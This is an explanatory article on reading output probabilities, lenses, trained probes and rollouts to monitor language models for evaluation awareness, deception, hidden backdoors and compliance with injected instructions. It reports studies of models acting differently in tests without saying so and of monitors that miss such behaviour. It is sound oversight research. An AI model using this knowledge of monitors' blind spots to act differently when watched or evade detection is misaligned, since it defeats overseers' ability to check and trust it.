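# Output Probabilities, Trained Probes and Sampled Runs as Signals for Overseeing Language Models

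## Where the three signals come from in a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given the conversation so far, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Companies use such models to build chatbots and agents, which run code, search the web and send messages with little supervision. An overseer, such as a safety team at the developer or an outside evaluator, has to check how these systems behave. The overseer most wants to know whether the model takes a claim to be true, whether it has recognised a test and whether it will misuse a password three steps from now, but the model's replies often don't answer these questions.

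Besides reading a language model's replies, an overseer can get three signals from the computation that produces them. The overseer can look at the probabilities the model assigns to words, train a probe (a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input), or run the model many times on the same prompt and count how often something happens.

### One prompt, from tokens to text

Suppose a user writes: "I'm locked out of the payroll server at work. How do I get past the login?" The message may come from a real employee or from a safety test, and the model may recognize when it is a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. This ability worries them because a test is informative only if the model would act the same way outside it.

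The program first splits the message into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The program then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a large model.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each update as two additions. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the vector. A feedforward block then takes that vector alone as input and adds its output to it. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

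After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector of the final token by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The product is one raw score per token, its logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here T is the temperature, which the user sets. With three candidate tokens at logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the temperature raises the top token's probability to 0.87, and doubling it lowers that probability to 0.51. The full set of probabilities is the output distribution, and the logarithm of any one of them is a logprob.

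The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation for the next token. Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, so a reply can take thousands of repetitions. One complete sampled response is called a rollout.

### Where each signal sits

Every run ends with an output distribution, and a score computed from it without any training is an output readout. For the payroll message, an overseer could compute the probability that the model's next sentence would be "The user might be testing", as *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness* (Aranguri, 2026) did for other prompts. The overseer can compute this probability even if the model never writes the sentence.

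A trained probe reads the model's activations, which are computed between the input and the output probabilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt opened with "You are talking to a real user" and the other with "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The paper averaged the differences between the paired activations to make a probe. Applied to the payroll message, a probe built this way measures how far the activation leans towards the evaluator side.

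Rollouts are additional runs of the model on the same message. For example, if an overseer samples 100 replies and 3 of them mention a test, the overseer estimates a 3% chance that a reply will mention one.

That last figure estimates the behaviour probability, which the output distribution already determines. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it, and the behaviour probability is the sum of those products over every response that shows the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so in practice people estimate the sum by sampling instead of computing it.

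Once the model is fixed, the text also determines the activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) therefore concludes that a probe can hold no information beyond what an analyst with unlimited computing power could work out from the full input and the model. But a probe can extract that information with little computation.

The signals can disagree badly. Heidari and colleagues found that their probe separated test prompts from real user messages in all six models they studied. But when they sampled three replies to each of 1,000 test prompts, a second model acting as judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's replies. The probe score also didn't identify which prompts produced the exceptions. Its rank correlation with the judge's score stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction in the activations did at least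 as well.

### Topic, belief and future action

Such disagreement arises partly because "the model knows it is a test" can mean several things. A detector may respond to the topic of the text, to how the model represents its own situation, or to what the model will do.

Topic is the easiest of these to measure by accident. A probe trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chat logs could succeed by recognising multiple-choice formatting, even if the model did not recognise the questions as a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, point out that a prompt's source is not a reliable label either, because ordinary users sometimes try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving and a benchmark item can look like an ordinary request. Asking the model afterwards changes the input, so the answer may not describe the original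 run. The choice of measure can even reverse a trend. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put the symbol § in its final answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep all talk of tests out of its reasoning. This gave them a label for recognition itself, but none of the ten probes they tried predicted it reliably. A probe built from the kind of contrast pairs that Heidari and colleagues used did no better than chance. The set-up may explain some of the failure, since the probes came from the model before this training, and the symbol tracked exam-like questions much better than suspicious requests. Still, the result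 is a reason not to assume that a probe that separates two sets of prompts also shows what the model has recognised.

Belief needs a definition before anyone can measure it. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes a statement:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result.
- The model asserts it once the overseer removes whatever pressure led it to say the opposite.
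- The model has learned training data that it could only have fitted by taking the statement as true.

They also give a case where the text alone isn't enough to tell whether a model is lying. Two models deny having the same hidden goal in the same words, but only one has the goal and is lying. Gao's point about activations holds for one known model, so it doesn't cover this case, where the difference is between two models.

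These grounds are working conventions, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives reasons to be cautious about relying on them. A prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what the model believes, so its odd statement is sincere. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so by learned reflex, without aiming to mislead her. Smith and colleagues think there may sometimes be no determinate answer to whether a current model believes something. Contextual evidence is the safest of the three grounds because a third party can check it.

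A model's actions can differ from both its beliefs and its words. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so and acting on it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams (2026), in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show that a model can act differently in tests without detectably mentioning them. They trained coding models to add type hints, which are optional notes on the kind of data a variable holds, more often in tests than in ordinary use. When they resampled one model's reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, the model still added type hints more often in tests, by 7.0 percentage points. In a smaller second model, the gap was 65.3 points. A signal that can be read from a model may also have little influence on its behaviour. In *Evaluation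 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), probes recovered a strong test signal, but adding the same direction to the activations at a single layer barely changed the behaviour of three models.

### Ranking, thresholds and rare events

Studies usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two test prompts, the positive cases, score 0.9 and 0.4, and three ordinary prompts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The test prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes of Heidari and colleagues exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each model, while the best of the ten probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried had a median of 0.66 across four benchmarks.

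An alarm also needs a threshold. At 0.35, both test prompts in the example set off the alarm, but so does one of the three ordinary prompts (a false-positive rate of 33%). At 0.6, none of the ordinary prompts set it off, but only one of the two test prompts does. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no overseer would use.

A high AUROC can hide a complete failure at a particular threshold. Gao monitored a small agent that had just read a tool result containing planted instructions, and predicted whether the agent would carry them out. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. The sample is small, with two fewer cases than the minimum Gao had set beforehand. The 5% limit was also strict, because it applied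 to ten attempts at each task taken together. But agents do get checked repeatedly, and false alarms compound. A 5% false alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks.

Rarity does more damage still. Suppose that one response in 10,000 contains sabotage, and that a detector catches every instance with a false-positive rate of only 1%. Among a million responses it flags all 100 bad ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99 alarms in 100 are false. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula for precision, the share of alarms that are true:

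precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Here π is the base rate, TPR the share of positives caught and FPR the false-positive rate. If half of all responses were bad, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Published evaluations are much closer to that case. In the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. When they set the attack rate at 2%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a detector of failing agent runs has a 10% false-positive rate. Its precision is 25% when 5% of runs fail and 6% when 1% do.

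A detector like the one in the sabotage example is still useful because it narrows a million responses to about 10,000 for closer review, but a single alarm from it cannot justify shutting a system down. For half the alarms to be true at that base rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. By Gao's formula, setting a threshold that keeps false alarms below that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent harmless cases, compared with at least 59 for a rate of 5%.

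### Calibration

An overseer who wants to treat a score as a probability needs it to be calibrated, so that about 80% of cases that score 0.8, for example, should turn out positive. Expected calibration error, the usual summary, sorts cases into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of positive cases. If 50 answers score 0.9 and 40 of them are right, and another 50 score 0.6 and 30 of them are right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, and the error is 0.05.

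How well a model's confidence is calibrated is separate from how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) note in *CALIBER* that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, which doesn't help anyone identify the wrong answers. They also distinguish confidence before reasoning, which concerns the model's chance of solving the problem, from confidence afterwards, which concerns the particular answer it reached.

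Softmax guarantees only that the probabilities sum to one. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested up to 20 models in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They found that many models tuned to follow instructions consistently put nearly all their probability on one answer to a multiple-choice question. Of the four measures they tried on long answers, only agreement among sampled responses was well calibrated.

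What a probe's score means also depends on the base rate. If a probe is calibrated on data that is half positive, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a case is positive. In a setting where only one case in 10,000 is positive, the same score means a chance of roughly 0.09%.

### Four questions for choosing a signal

The three signals differ in how much computation and labelled data they need. Tillman and Mossing (2025) observe in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* that a probe can add little or no computation at run time, because it reuses computation the model has already done, but may need many labelled examples. Asking the model a question about a text needs no labels but takes extra computation each time. For rollouts, the computation grows with the number of samples.

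Overfitting depends on how many choices the overseer makes while looking at the data. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit accidental patterns in its training examples. A person who tries fifty test sentences and keeps the best can overfit too, though to a lesser degree. Manipulation concerns how a signal changes once training rewards the model for lowering it, or once the model has a reason to hide. Certification concerns which claims a signal can support, such as "this prompt looks like a test" or "fewer than one response in 10,000 will do harm", and with what confidence.

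## Scores computed from the model's own output probabilities

Computing a score from the model's output probabilities requires no labelled data, so the overseer only has to choose where in the text to read the probabilities and which words to look for. Both choices can change the result considerably.

### A question with two answers

The simplest readout adds a question to the text. After the payroll message, an overseer could append "Is this message a test? Answer Yes or No." and compare the logits of the two answers at the point where the reply would begin:

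d = z(Yes) − z(No) = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

The two differences are equal at a temperature of 1 because softmax divides both probabilities by the same sum, which cancels. If d is above zero, Yes is the more likely reply.

This kind of score goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They had a model answer questions, then showed it each question with its own answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They called the probability of "True" P(True). For a model with 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct more often than answers in general, across tasks that included trivia, arithmetic and code. The probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them. Showing the model several other answers it had sampled before asking about one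 of them also helped. Judging these answers is hard partly because models tend to rate their own samples as plausible.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models tuned with human feedback looked badly calibrated, and that dividing the logits by a single temperature mostly fixed this on several evaluations. For example, when the logit for Yes exceeds the logit for No by d = 4, the probability of Yes (counting only the two answers) is 0.98, and a temperature of 2.5 lowers it to 0.83. Because the correction divides every d by the same number, it can't change how cases rank, so it doesn't help an overseer who only needs a ranking. These results are for 2022 models. In newer tests by Müller and colleagues, many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option, which is a reason to check calibration again for each model.

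The logit difference between two answers can also depend on their order, because a model may favour whichever comes first. Donnelly and colleagues used such a difference in one of their attempts to detect when their model had recognised a test. They fed the model's activations into an Activation Oracle, a copy of the original model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, and asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They computed the difference for both orders and also averaged the two. If d is the difference without any order effect and the first option gets a bonus b, the two results are d + b and d − b, and their average is d.

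The best of the 18 versions named deployment first and reached a median AUROC of 0.632 over four benchmarks. The original model, given the same question without the fine-tuning, reached 0.362, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the sign of the original model's score would have given 0.638, slightly better than the oracle, but an overseer would have needed labelled examples to know that the sign should be reversed.

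### Keeping only the allowed answers

The answer projection discards all words except the allowed answers and rescales what remains:

projection(a) = P(a) / Σ_b P(b), where b runs over the allowed answers

Suppose P(Yes) = 0.06 and P(No) = 0.14. The projection for Yes is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. A model with P(Yes) = 0.30 and P(No) = 0.70 gets the same projection, but in the first case 80% of the probability lies on other words. The first model was most likely about to write something else, perhaps "I can't tell" or a refusal. An overseer who records only the 0.30 cannot distinguish the two cases, so it makes sense to also record the total probability on the allowed answers, which is 0.20 in the first case.

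With two answers, the projection equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit difference. Here d is log(0.06 / 0.14), or about −0.85. The projection increases with d, so the two scores rank cases identically and have the same AUROC.

Some of the missing 80% may be the same answers in another spelling. If "yes" has a probability of 0.03, "YES" 0.01 and "no" 0.01, the totals become 0.10 for Yes and 0.15 for No, and the projection rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, adds up such variants explicitly. Rana wanted the probability that a reply would begin with a particular word, such as Paris, and summed over the ways v of writing it (in various capitalisations, with and without a leading space):

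P(word) = Σ_v P(v) × P(the word ends after v)

The last factor excludes "Parisian".

Rana's sum can also help forecast whether a model will obey an instruction not to use a word. Rana computed it for 2,500 prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and then told the model not to use the word. The model used it anyway in 5% of samples when the original probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. The averages follow a smooth curve, but single prompts scatter widely around it, so an overseer could estimate the failure rate for a class of prompts but not reliably for one prompt.

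An answer's spelling variants are easy to list, but it can be paraphrased in endless ways. For example, "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" answer the same question. To avoid this problem, Kadavath and colleagues showed the model lettered options and read only the probabilities of the letters, each of which is a single token. In that format their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, but replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration clearly worse.

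### Forcing an answer before the reasoning ends

A model that writes out its reasoning gives its answer only at the end, perhaps thousands of tokens later. In forced answering, the overseer cuts the chain of thought short, appends a cue such as "The final answer is", and reads the probabilities of the options. Repeating this at several cuts shows how the answer develops. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana et al., 2026) used the technique alongside trained probes.

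Coding tasks have no lettered options, so Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, use a version that samples answers. They cut the reasoning after 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its length, add a fixed cue, and draw four answers at each cut. The commitment at a cut is the share of those answers that match the one the model eventually gave, ignoring differences in spacing. The overall score, ψ, is the area under the commitment curve, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the five commitments are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, then ψ is 0.5. If all four answers match at every cut, ψ is 1. This method takes 20 extra short runs per response, and a variant with a single cut at 25% takes four.

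A high ψ means that the model was disposed to give its final answer early in its reasoning. Zhou and Tao wanted to catch models that cheat by hard-coding the result of a visible test, a shortcut available from the first line of reasoning. But they stress that the score measures early commitment, not cheating. An honest model would presumably also commit early on an easy problem.

Forced answering also makes the model continue from text it would not have produced by itself. Text is on-policy if the monitored model produced it, so a chain of thought that is cut off after a quarter of its length and followed by a cue for the final answer is off-policy. The probabilities after the cue show what the model would answer if stopped there, but they don't show that it had already decided, since the cue may have prompted a guess.

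### The probability of a whole sentence

The readouts so far need a question or a cue. An overseer can instead compute how likely the model is to write a particular sentence of its own accord. As with a whole response, this forced-sentence probability is the product over the tokens s₁ to sₙ:

P(sentence | text) = P(s₁ | text) × P(s₂ | text, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | text, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The overseer appends the sentence to the text and runs the model over it once. At each position the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the overseer records the one for the token that comes next in the sentence. Suppose the five tokens of "The user might be testing" get probabilities of 0.02, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The probability of the sentence is their product, 0.00108. Someone who sampled continuations from the same point would see the sentence about once in 930 attempts, and a set of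 100 samples would have about a 90% chance of not including it.

Nearly all such probabilities are small, and much of the reason is unrelated to testing. Here the first token alone contributes a factor of 0.02, because a sentence can start in many ways. Longer sentences also tend to have lower probabilities. Comparing the same sentence across prompts is therefore more meaningful than comparing a short sentence with a long one.

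The product also includes the probability of every other sentence that begins with these words, such as "The user might be testing a backup login", which would be natural to write about the payroll message. If all these sentences did express the suspicion, the product would be a lower bound on the probability that the model expresses it, because it leaves out all other wordings, such as "This looks like an evaluation".

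The forced words aren't on-policy, but the product of their probabilities is still exactly the probability that the model would write the sentence unprompted. Anything the overseer reads after the forced words can mislead, because it depends on a context that the model may rarely reach by itself. In the example, "testing" has a probability of 0.4 after "The user might be", but the model reaches that point by itself only 0.27% of the time, so the probability of the whole sentence is only 0.0011.

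### A monitor for suspicions the model does not write down

Aranguri, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, used this calculation to build a "logit monitor" for evaluation awareness. At every sentence boundary in the chain of thought, the monitor computes the probability that the next sentence is "The user might be testing". A prompt's score is the highest value at any boundary in any of its rollouts. Aranguri compared this with the usual method, in which a second model (GPT-5.4) reads the rollouts and the score is the share that mention a test.

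The main experiments used Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The test prompts came from Fortress, a benchmark on risks to national security and public safety, and the ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With a single rollout per prompt, the logit monitor separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.79. The judge's AUROC levelled off at 0.75, even with 100 rollouts per prompt. Tied scores may partly explain the judge's lower result. If most prompts never lead to an explicit mention, they all score zero, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

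The monitor worked even at the start of the chain of thought, before the model had reasoned, where "The user might be testing" gave an AUROC of 0.74 and "This is clearly a test" gave 0.83. The second phrase did better at this point because Kimi tends to write the first in the middle of its reasoning. With more rollouts, the first phrase did better than the second.

Fortress and WildChat differ in topic as well as in purpose, so a score that only rises with dangerous subjects would also separate them. Aranguri's other task is less open to this objection because it uses only Fortress prompts, whose topics may still vary, but far less than between Fortress and WildChat's everyday chats. The task is to predict which prompts will lead to at least one mention of a test in 100 rollouts. Before any reasoning, the logit monitor reached 0.77 with its usual phrase and 0.83 with "This is clearly a test".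 With one rollout, it did better than the judge did with ten.

Aranguri also checked whether the score depends mainly on the prompt or on the individual run. Whether a run mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variance in its score, while whether any run of the same prompt did so explained 24.9%. When Aranguri removed all runs that mentioned a test, the AUROC fell by less than 0.02 on both tasks. So the monitor can find prompts that make the model suspect a test, even from runs that don't mention one, but it is nearly useless for finding which of a hundred runs of a prompt mentions a test.

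The result held on Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model, where one scored rollout again beat 100 judged ones on both tasks. It also held for Kimi on prompts from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating risky situations. However, Aranguri points out that the Petri prompts came with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) and the WildChat prompts did not, which may have made the two sets easier to tell apart.

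It is surprising that one sentence is enough, because only 13.3% of the sentences that the judge flagged on Fortress began with "The user might be testing" and 0.2% with "This is clearly a test". The probabilities of these two phrases are moderately correlated across Fortress (0.59). The probability of "This is a fictional scenario", which Kimi also writes, has a correlation of only 0.08 with that of the first phrase and may reflect a different kind of doubt. Aranguri chose the first phrase because Kimi often uses it, but switched to the second for Petri because it gave a stronger signal there, which is a mild form of fitting to the data.

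Readers of the post on LessWrong raised the more basic difficulty that the monitor relies on the model's tendency to put its suspicion into words. One reader asked how the monitor would perform on models that behave differently in tests but never mention them, and expected activation-based methods to do better. Aranguri agrees that probes could detect awareness that a model is not inclined to express. Donnelly and colleagues' model would be hard for the monitor for the same reason, because its training made it mention tests much less often in its reasoning.

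Another reader suggested scoring "I am in evaluation" against "I am in deployment", which would cancel some of the irrelevant variation in phrasing. Aranguri had tried this for a few hours without success. Models rarely write that a conversation is real, and when Kimi writes "This is a genuine request", it has usually just expressed doubt that the request is genuine.

A high score may also matter less than an actual remark about being tested. In earlier work with Joseph Bloom, Aranguri found that such remarks in the chain of thought make Kimi refuse more often on Fortress. If the written remark causes the refusal, two runs with the same score can still end differently, because the remark may appear in only one of them.

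### Reading the middle layers with the output matrix

All these scores use the distribution after the last layer. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same final step to an activation h from an earlier layer ℓ:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before unembedding. The lens gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary, as though the model had stopped at layer ℓ. It starts from activations but requires no training, which is also the main advantage of an output readout.

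Rana tracked a forbidden word's probability through the model's 28 layers to see where the instruction to avoid the word takes effect. In the first 22 layers, the probability was near zero with or without the instruction. The difference arose in the last six. Among prompts where the word was a very likely answer, its final probability was about 0.93 without the instruction. With the instruction, the probability fell to 0.22 when the model complied and only to 0.86 when it failed to comply.

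At the last layer, the logit lens reproduces the model's output exactly. At earlier layers it is an approximation, because it assumes that concepts are already stored in a form the output matrix can decode. Training does not enforce this. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, summarise earlier evidence that the readings favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail altogether on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that function vectors (directions in the activations that make a model carry out a task) can steer a model even where the logit lens cannot decode them.

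In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed check on reasoning. They applied the logit lens at each step of a chain of thought, in nine open models and on seven benchmarks, and counted the model as committed once the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. At an average of 61.9% of steps, this measure agreed with whether the answer had already appeared in the written text. Because the result depends heavily on whether the lens is reliable, they compared it with two other methods.

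Patchscopes inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model describe its content. It agreed with the lens on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layers. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens did not. This happened at about a quarter of steps, while the reverse happened at 0.0% of steps in the middle layers and 1.5% in the final ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative. The results are also consistent with a Patchscopes prompt that finds the answer too readily, and the comparison can't show which method was wrong.

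The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output. It agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because both lenses end in the same output matrix, and raw agreement is high whenever most steps fall on the same side of the threshold.

Forcing the model to answer early is a more independent test. Li and colleagues took 2,088 responses in which the lens reading had settled while the text went on, cut each at the settled step with the highest reading, and made the model answer. Its accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step of the same response, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The reading therefore carries information about what the model would answer, but it only roughly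 locates the step at which the model's answer becomes fixed.

In one example, the lens detected that the model was about to write its answer but missed the step in which the model worked it out. The model proved in one step that a sum had a minimum of 16, but the lens gave 16 a probability of 0.00 there. In the next step the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability jumped to 1.00.

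### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a correction at Anthropic. Their Jacobian lens replaces the skipped layers with an estimate of what those layers usually do. A small nudge to an activation at layer ℓ shifts the vectors after the last layer, at the same token and at every later one. The Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives, describes that shift. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 passages of ordinary text and took the average:

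J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over passages, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves activations unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. To see what J_ℓ adds otherwise, suppose activations had only two numbers, and the output matrix matched (1, 0) to "general" and (0, 1) to "Mars". If a middle layer stores Mars as (1, 0) and later layers swap the two numbers, the logit lens gives "general" at that middle layer. The averaged Jacobian includes the swap, so the Jacobian lens gives "Mars".

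Because the method averages over later positions, the reading lists words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, either now or later. In an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. The word "orange" topped the list at several layers, but nothing in the output distribution at that point indicated it.

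Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt in which the model must work out a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this concept most reliably on all six, with a modest lead over the logit lens on two and a substantial lead on the other four. The tuned lens came last because it is trained to predict the final output. On a prompt whose answer, red, depends on identifying Mars, the tuned lens produced "red" from 38% of the way through the layers, which displaced the intermediate concept.

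They also found that the logit and tuned lenses rarely agree on the top word in the middle layers. This is compatible with the 99% agreement reported by Li and colleagues, who checked only whether one particular answer had passed a threshold. Two lenses can agree on that while ranking all other words differently.

Each passage used to fit the lens requires one forward pass and as many backward passes as an activation has entries, according to Petrowitsch and colleagues. The lens is fitted once per model, and each reading afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication. Gurnee and colleagues found that even ten passages gave a better lens than the two older ones. Because the fitting uses no labels, the overseer has little opportunity to tailor the lens to the behaviour in question, but can still do so to some extent when choosing which words to count afterwards.

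That choice made a large difference in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment. They tried 22 ways of scoring words about evaluation and deployment. The best reached a median AUROC of 0.717 in predicting when their model would mark a prompt as a test, compared with 0.661 for the best probe. A word list from Anthropic reached 0.531 at the same position. Even the best score's AUROC ranged from 0.821 on WildChat to 0.516 on a set of prompts built to trigger evaluation awareness, and they don't consider it reliable.

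Other uses suggest that the lens is better at comparing models than at judging a single reply. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) exposed one of each pair of small Qwen1.5 models to harmful examples, then trained both to refuse harmful requests equally often. They counted the words for harmful goals and methods among the lens's top 20 while the models refused. The exposed models had more, but the largest average gap at any of the three model sizes was 0.106 words out of 20. A gap that small can show up in an average over 800 prompts but not in a single response.

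Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. They used the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to translate the difference in weights between a tampered model and its original into words. Within single layers, the Jacobian lens usually ranked the telltale word higher than the logit lens did. It rarely helped when all layers were combined, because it also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. A refined version, the J++-lens, put a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but fitting it requires labelled tasks, so the method no longer works without training data.

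When Gurnee and colleagues started Claude's reply with words that went against its usual preferences, the token "BUT" appeared in the lens readings. Kadavath and colleagues had noted in 2022 that nothing in their set-up told a model which tokens it had written. The later result suggests that a model can still detect when forced words conflict with its preferences, which is another reason to be careful with any signal read after forced text.

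Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can only show single tokens. "Prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three relate. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and some readings from later layers make no sense either. Most of the published results come from large models, and the LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method did not replicate on that small model from 2019.

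An empty reading is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers put false statements in a model's instructions, searched the lens readings for words related to falsehood, and found no sign that the model treated the statements as false. The model may have accepted them, or it may have stored its disbelief in a form that the lens doesn't read. Gurnee and colleagues found that well-practised computations can bypass the representations that the lens detects, and they warn that misbehaviour made automatic by training might do the same.

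## Probes trained on the model's activations

Unlike output readouts and lenses, which can only test for things the model might say, a probe can test for any property that affects the activations, even one with no obvious wording, as long as someone can supply labelled examples of it.

### From labelled text to a score

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a probe for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They made two conversations from each of 306 true statements, one with a system prompt that describes the assistant as honest and one with a system prompt that describes it as deceptive. In both, the user asks for a fact and the assistant begins the same reply, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply stops five words before the end of the statement, so it could still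 end truthfully or with a lie.

They then ran the model over every conversation and stored the activations at a single layer. They kept only the activations for the reply tokens, because a probe given activations from the system prompt could succeed just by detecting the word "deceptive".

The next step is to fit a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each entry of the activation x, plus a constant b:

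p = σ(w · x + b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b)))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If activations had only two entries, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5, the activation (1, 0.5) would have a weighted sum, including the constant, of 1 and a score of 0.73. The probe has one weight per entry plus the constant, so it has 4,097 parameters for activations with 4,096 entries and 8,193 for activations with 8,192 entries, a realistic width for a model with 70 billion parameters.

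Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones. To limit overfitting, Bajwa and Poesio added a penalty on the sum of the squared weights.

A simpler method, which needs no fitting, uses the difference between the average positive and average negative activations as the weights. Heidari and colleagues used it for evaluation awareness. Bajwa and Poesio compared it with logistic regression. For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was better at detection, but adding the difference of averages to the activations changed the model's behaviour more. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), the pattern reversed. So the direction that detects a behaviour best is not always the one that changes it most when added to the activations.

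The overseer also has to choose a layer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) trained probes on a small Qwen3 model to tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The AUROC stayed between 0.50 and 0.60 through layer 4 and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. They chose the layer using only training data, because trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best result would overstate the probe's performance.

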